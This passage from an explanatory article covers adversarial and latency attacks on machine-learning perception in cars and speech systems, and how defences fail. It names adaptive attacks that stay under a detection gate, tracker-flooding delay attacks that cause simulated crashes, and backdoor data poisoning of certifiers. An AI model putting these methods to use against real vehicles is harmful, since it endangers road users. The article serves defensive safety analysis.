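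The attacks in that table did not account for the defence. In an adaptive test on another speech model, RawGAT-ST, the gated purifier scored 14.17% and DiffPure 18.33%. These scores add the error without an attack to the error under attack, so lower is again better. Under attack alone, the errors were 13.33% and 14.17%, a difference of about one recording in the 120 attacked fakes. Most of the gated purifier's advantage therefore came from leaving unattacked speech alone. On AASIST, rounding the sound values beat both purifiers, with a combined score of 20.00%, compared with 25.00% for the gated purifier and 29.17% for DiffPure.

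The gate flagged at least 90% of static attacks on each model, but only 33.3% and 34.2% of adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks that got past it lowered d to just below the threshold, so the strong purification never ran. The attacker used BPDA with 20 steps. Tests with BPDA had greatly overestimated DiffPure's robustness on images, so a better attack would probably succeed more often. Kayhan and Yan also expect that more steps or more random draws could widen the gap.

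Their timings closely follow the formula for the average. On AASIST, the light purification took 6.05 seconds and the strong one 42.34 seconds on a workstation graphics processor. The gate flagged 5.1% of unattacked recordings, which gives an average of about 8.2 seconds for unattacked recordings. A flagged recording took about 48 seconds. Even the light purification would be too slow for a moving car, which would travel 168 m at 100 km/h before the purification finished.

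The audio results support selective repair, but they do not show that a camera system could do it in time. Unlike a driving system, a bank can hold a suspicious input for a minute, and a mistake about one input does not change what the next one contains.

### Attacks that aim for delay

To cause a delay, an attacker has to set off the same gate they would have to evade to get a wrong label. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) measured such delay attacks on image classification. A small model on a device answers when it is confident and sends other pictures to a larger model on a server. The attack changes each picture by at most 8/255 to narrow the gap between the small model's two highest probabilities. This raised the share of pictures sent to the server from 46.3% to 99.9%.

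The small model takes 1.30 ms per picture and the large one 27.4 ms, so the average computing time rose from 14 to 29 ms. The increase was limited because the gate already sent almost half of all pictures to the server. In the car design, where alarms are normally rare, forcing p from 2.5% to 100% would raise the average from 10 to 205 ms.

The GateDrain paper limits the damage by capping how many pictures may reach the server and using the small model's answer for the rest. A car could likewise allow only a few repairs a second, which would guarantee that the rest of the software had time to run. But it would then have to accept or reject any further flagged frames without repairing them. An attacker could use up the allowance by triggering alarms with harmless patterns before showing the harmful one.

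An attacker can also delay perception software that has no defence. A tracker links the detector's boxes across frames by comparing each new box with each object it already follows. If an attack makes the detector report many nonexistent objects, the number of comparisons grows quickly, and the false objects stay in memory for later frames. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that an attack called SlowTrack raised the average number of objects in memory from 20.5 to 1,677.7. Tracking time rose from 3.27 to 139.90 ms on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer built for robots and vehicles.

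A slowdown in one step does not always make the whole system late. If that step normally takes a fraction f of the total time T, and an attack makes it A times slower, the total becomes 1 + f(A − 1) times as long. The system misses a deadline D only if

A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f

For example, if the whole system takes 20 ms, including 5 ms for the attack detector, and the deadline is 33 ms, an attacker has to make the detector about 3.6 times slower before the system misses the deadline. A gated reconstructor makes the attack easier, because a single alarm triggers it and adds 200 ms without the attacker having to slow any step down.

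*TrackFlood*, a more recent attack, shows how much the size of the perturbation matters. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) prepared one fixed pattern per perturbation budget and applied it to every frame of recorded driving, with the same 33 ms deadline as in the worked example. The table gives the combined slowdown of detection and tracking for the detector YOLOv10, with the share of missed deadlines in brackets.

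| Tracker | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 1.47× (0%) | 2.59× (0%) | 6.90× (62%) |
| OC-SORT | 2.11× (0%) | 4.37× (17%) | 13.54× (100%) |
| BoT-SORT with camera-motion correction | 1.14× (12%) | 1.51× (70%) | 3.30× (100%) |

At the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, the attack caused measurable delay but no missed deadlines with the first two trackers. BoT-SORT slowed the least in relative terms but missed some deadlines because its slow motion correction leaves little spare time. Whether a system misses deadlines therefore depends as much on its spare time as on the slowdown. The attacker needs full knowledge of the detector and the ability to alter camera frames digitally.

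Capping the number of boxes that reach the tracker reduces the slowdown, but it can discard real objects. With another detector, RT-DETR, a cap of ten boxes reduced the slowdown at 8/255 from 1.08× to 1.01× but also discarded 58% of the boxes on clean frames. The cap keeps the most confident boxes, so an attacker who knew about it might push a real pedestrian off the list by making false objects score higher. Gu and colleagues did not test that attack.

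Attackers can also exploit a design with several branches by targeting the one that needs the most computation. *AESOP* (2026) describes a traffic-monitoring system that recognises people on one branch and reads cars' number plates on another. An attack on the car branch increased computation by a factor of 1,254, while an attack with the same budget on the person branch increased it by a factor of only 41. In a layered defence, the repair path needs the most computation, so an attacker who knows the design will target it.

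The evidence that such attacks work on real roads is mixed. The survey by Gu and colleagues cites an independent evaluation of four attacks that flood a detector with false boxes. The attacks did not transfer between versions or sizes of the same model, and on graphics processors they could not cause delays of even 100 ms. *SlowPerception* (2024) also reports that slowing the object detector alone rarely causes crashes, because driving software usually caps the number of boxes. Its attack therefore targets detection and tracking together, using projected patterns. The survey gives the attack's average physical-world delay as 2.5 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h covers 69 m.

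### When errors and delays become crashes

Trackers tolerate many wrong detector outputs. The survey cites earlier work in which an attack had to fool the detector in more than 98% of frames to change the tracking result. This helps explain why attacks that often fooled a stop-sign detector did not make a simulated car miss a stop at common speeds. Errors that persist while the car is setting its speed are more dangerous, as the collisions under CAP-Attack showed.

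Delay attacks bypass this protection because the slow component is the tracker itself. In simulations with Baidu Apollo, SlowTrack caused crashes in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier delay attacks. SlowPerception caused collisions in 97% of its simulated runs. These rates apply to particular software and scenes, and they also depend on how the car responds to a late result. According to the survey, a similar delay would cause a loss of service instead of a collision if the system stopped safely when its perception was late.

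No published test establishes how a complete design with detection, rejection and reconstruction would perform on the road. The survey found no defence whose designers had shown that it limits the workload an attack creates across a whole system, from the input to an outcome such as a collision. Component tests can also miss hazards that the defence itself causes, such as those some filters caused in the CAP-Attack simulations.

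### What can follow a rejection

A fallback has to be safe in continuous use, because an attacker may be able to trigger it at will. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) studied systems that give a label only when they can prove that no small change to the input would alter it. They planted a hidden trigger by adding 1% of manipulated data to the training set, which cut the share of provable labels by up to 95 percentage points when the trigger was present. The proofs remained valid, but the fallback had to handle nearly every input that carried the trigger. This attacker has to influence training, but an attacker could make CCAT reject nearly every handwritten digit with tiny changes to the input alone.

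A car has five main options after a rejection, and each is unsafe in some situations.

| Response | Suits | Unsafe when |
|---|---|---|
| Use the last good estimate | a gap of a few frames | the car ahead brakes or something new appears |
| Use another sensor | distances and solid obstacles | the same object fools both sensors, or the car needs to read a sign |
| Slow down | uncertainty lasting a second or so | traffic behind is close and fast |
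| Stop | a lasting loss of perception | the car is in a motorway lane, a tunnel or on a level crossing |
| Hand over to the driver | a problem noticed well in advance | the driver is inattentive or there is none |

**The last good estimate** becomes outdated quickly. If the software assumes the car ahead is keeping its speed when it is braking at 8 m/s², the estimated gap will be too long by 1 m after half a second, 4 m after one second and 16 m after two. At a normal following distance, holding an estimate for half a second may be acceptable, but holding it for two seconds is not. Holding an estimate also doesn't help with a pedestrian who first appears in a rejected frame.

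The best fallback for a distance estimate is another sensor, unless the same object can fool both, as the misshapen traffic cone fooled lidar and camera. Lidar also cannot supply the limit printed on a speed-limit sign. A stored map could, except at new roadworks.

**Slowing down** gives every other part of the system more time. A mild reduction in speed is usually harmless, but hard braking is not. With the persistence assumed earlier, a car that braked after every half-second burst of false alarms would do so two or three times an hour. An attacker could also trigger the braking with a roadside pattern.

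Stopping is the only option that needs no perception once the car is stationary, but the car still has to choose where to stop. Braking from 100 km/h at 8 m/s² takes 48 m, and pulling over requires the perception the system has just lost. Anyone who can cause a rejection could strand cars or block a road.

Handing control to the driver works only if the driver has time to understand the situation. If that takes five seconds, a car at 100 km/h travels 139 m before the driver takes over. With a dozen false alarms an hour, drivers would probably learn to ignore the warning.

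A sensible design would combine these responses in stages. It could hold the last estimate for a few frames while increasing the following distance, then rely on other sensors and slow gently, and stop or hand over control only if the problem lasted. This makes brief false alarms nearly harmless. However, the vehicle may respond too late to a sudden danger in the first half second, so a separate obstacle check should run throughout and be able to brake at any stage.

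### Common causes, deadlines and a safe state

Safety engineers have long dealt with redundant parts that fail together. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems. It requires an analysis of dependent failures wherever a safety argument relies on parts being independent. Dependent failures include common-cause failures, in which one event disables several parts, and cascading failures, in which one part's failure causes another to fail.

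The worked example is exposed to both common-cause and cascading failures. The detector, reconstructor and perception model all depend on one camera, and probably on one power supply and similar training data, so a dirty lens or a well-made adversarial pattern could defeat all three. If they also share a processor, a burst of repairs could delay the detector or the perception model, which would be a cascading failure. Separate hardware or strict limits on each program's computing time can prevent this delay, but they can't stop a dirty lens or an adversarial pattern from defeating all three components.

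A perception model can misread a sign even when no component has failed. ISO 21448 addresses such hazards, which arise when a system works as designed but its design or performance is inadequate. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with the safety of AI in road vehicles. Deliberate attacks fall mainly under the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434. A reject decision concerns all of these areas because a fault, an unusual scene or an attack may trigger the same alarm, and the car's systems often cannot identify the cause.

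ISO 26262 also requires detection and response to fit within the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The worst-case delay must fit, not just the average. In the worked example, waiting for a third flagged frame takes 67 ms after the first, and checking, repairing and rechecking that frame takes another 210 ms. At 100 km/h, the car travels 7.7 m in those 277 ms, before the fallback begins.

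The response has to end in a safe state, which the standard defines as an operating mode without an unreasonable level of risk. Withholding a label is not enough, because the car is still moving. A parking assistant at walking pace may only need to stop the car. On a motorway, the car may have to continue for several hundred metres to reach a hard shoulder, so it needs enough working perception to get there after the main camera system has rejected its input.
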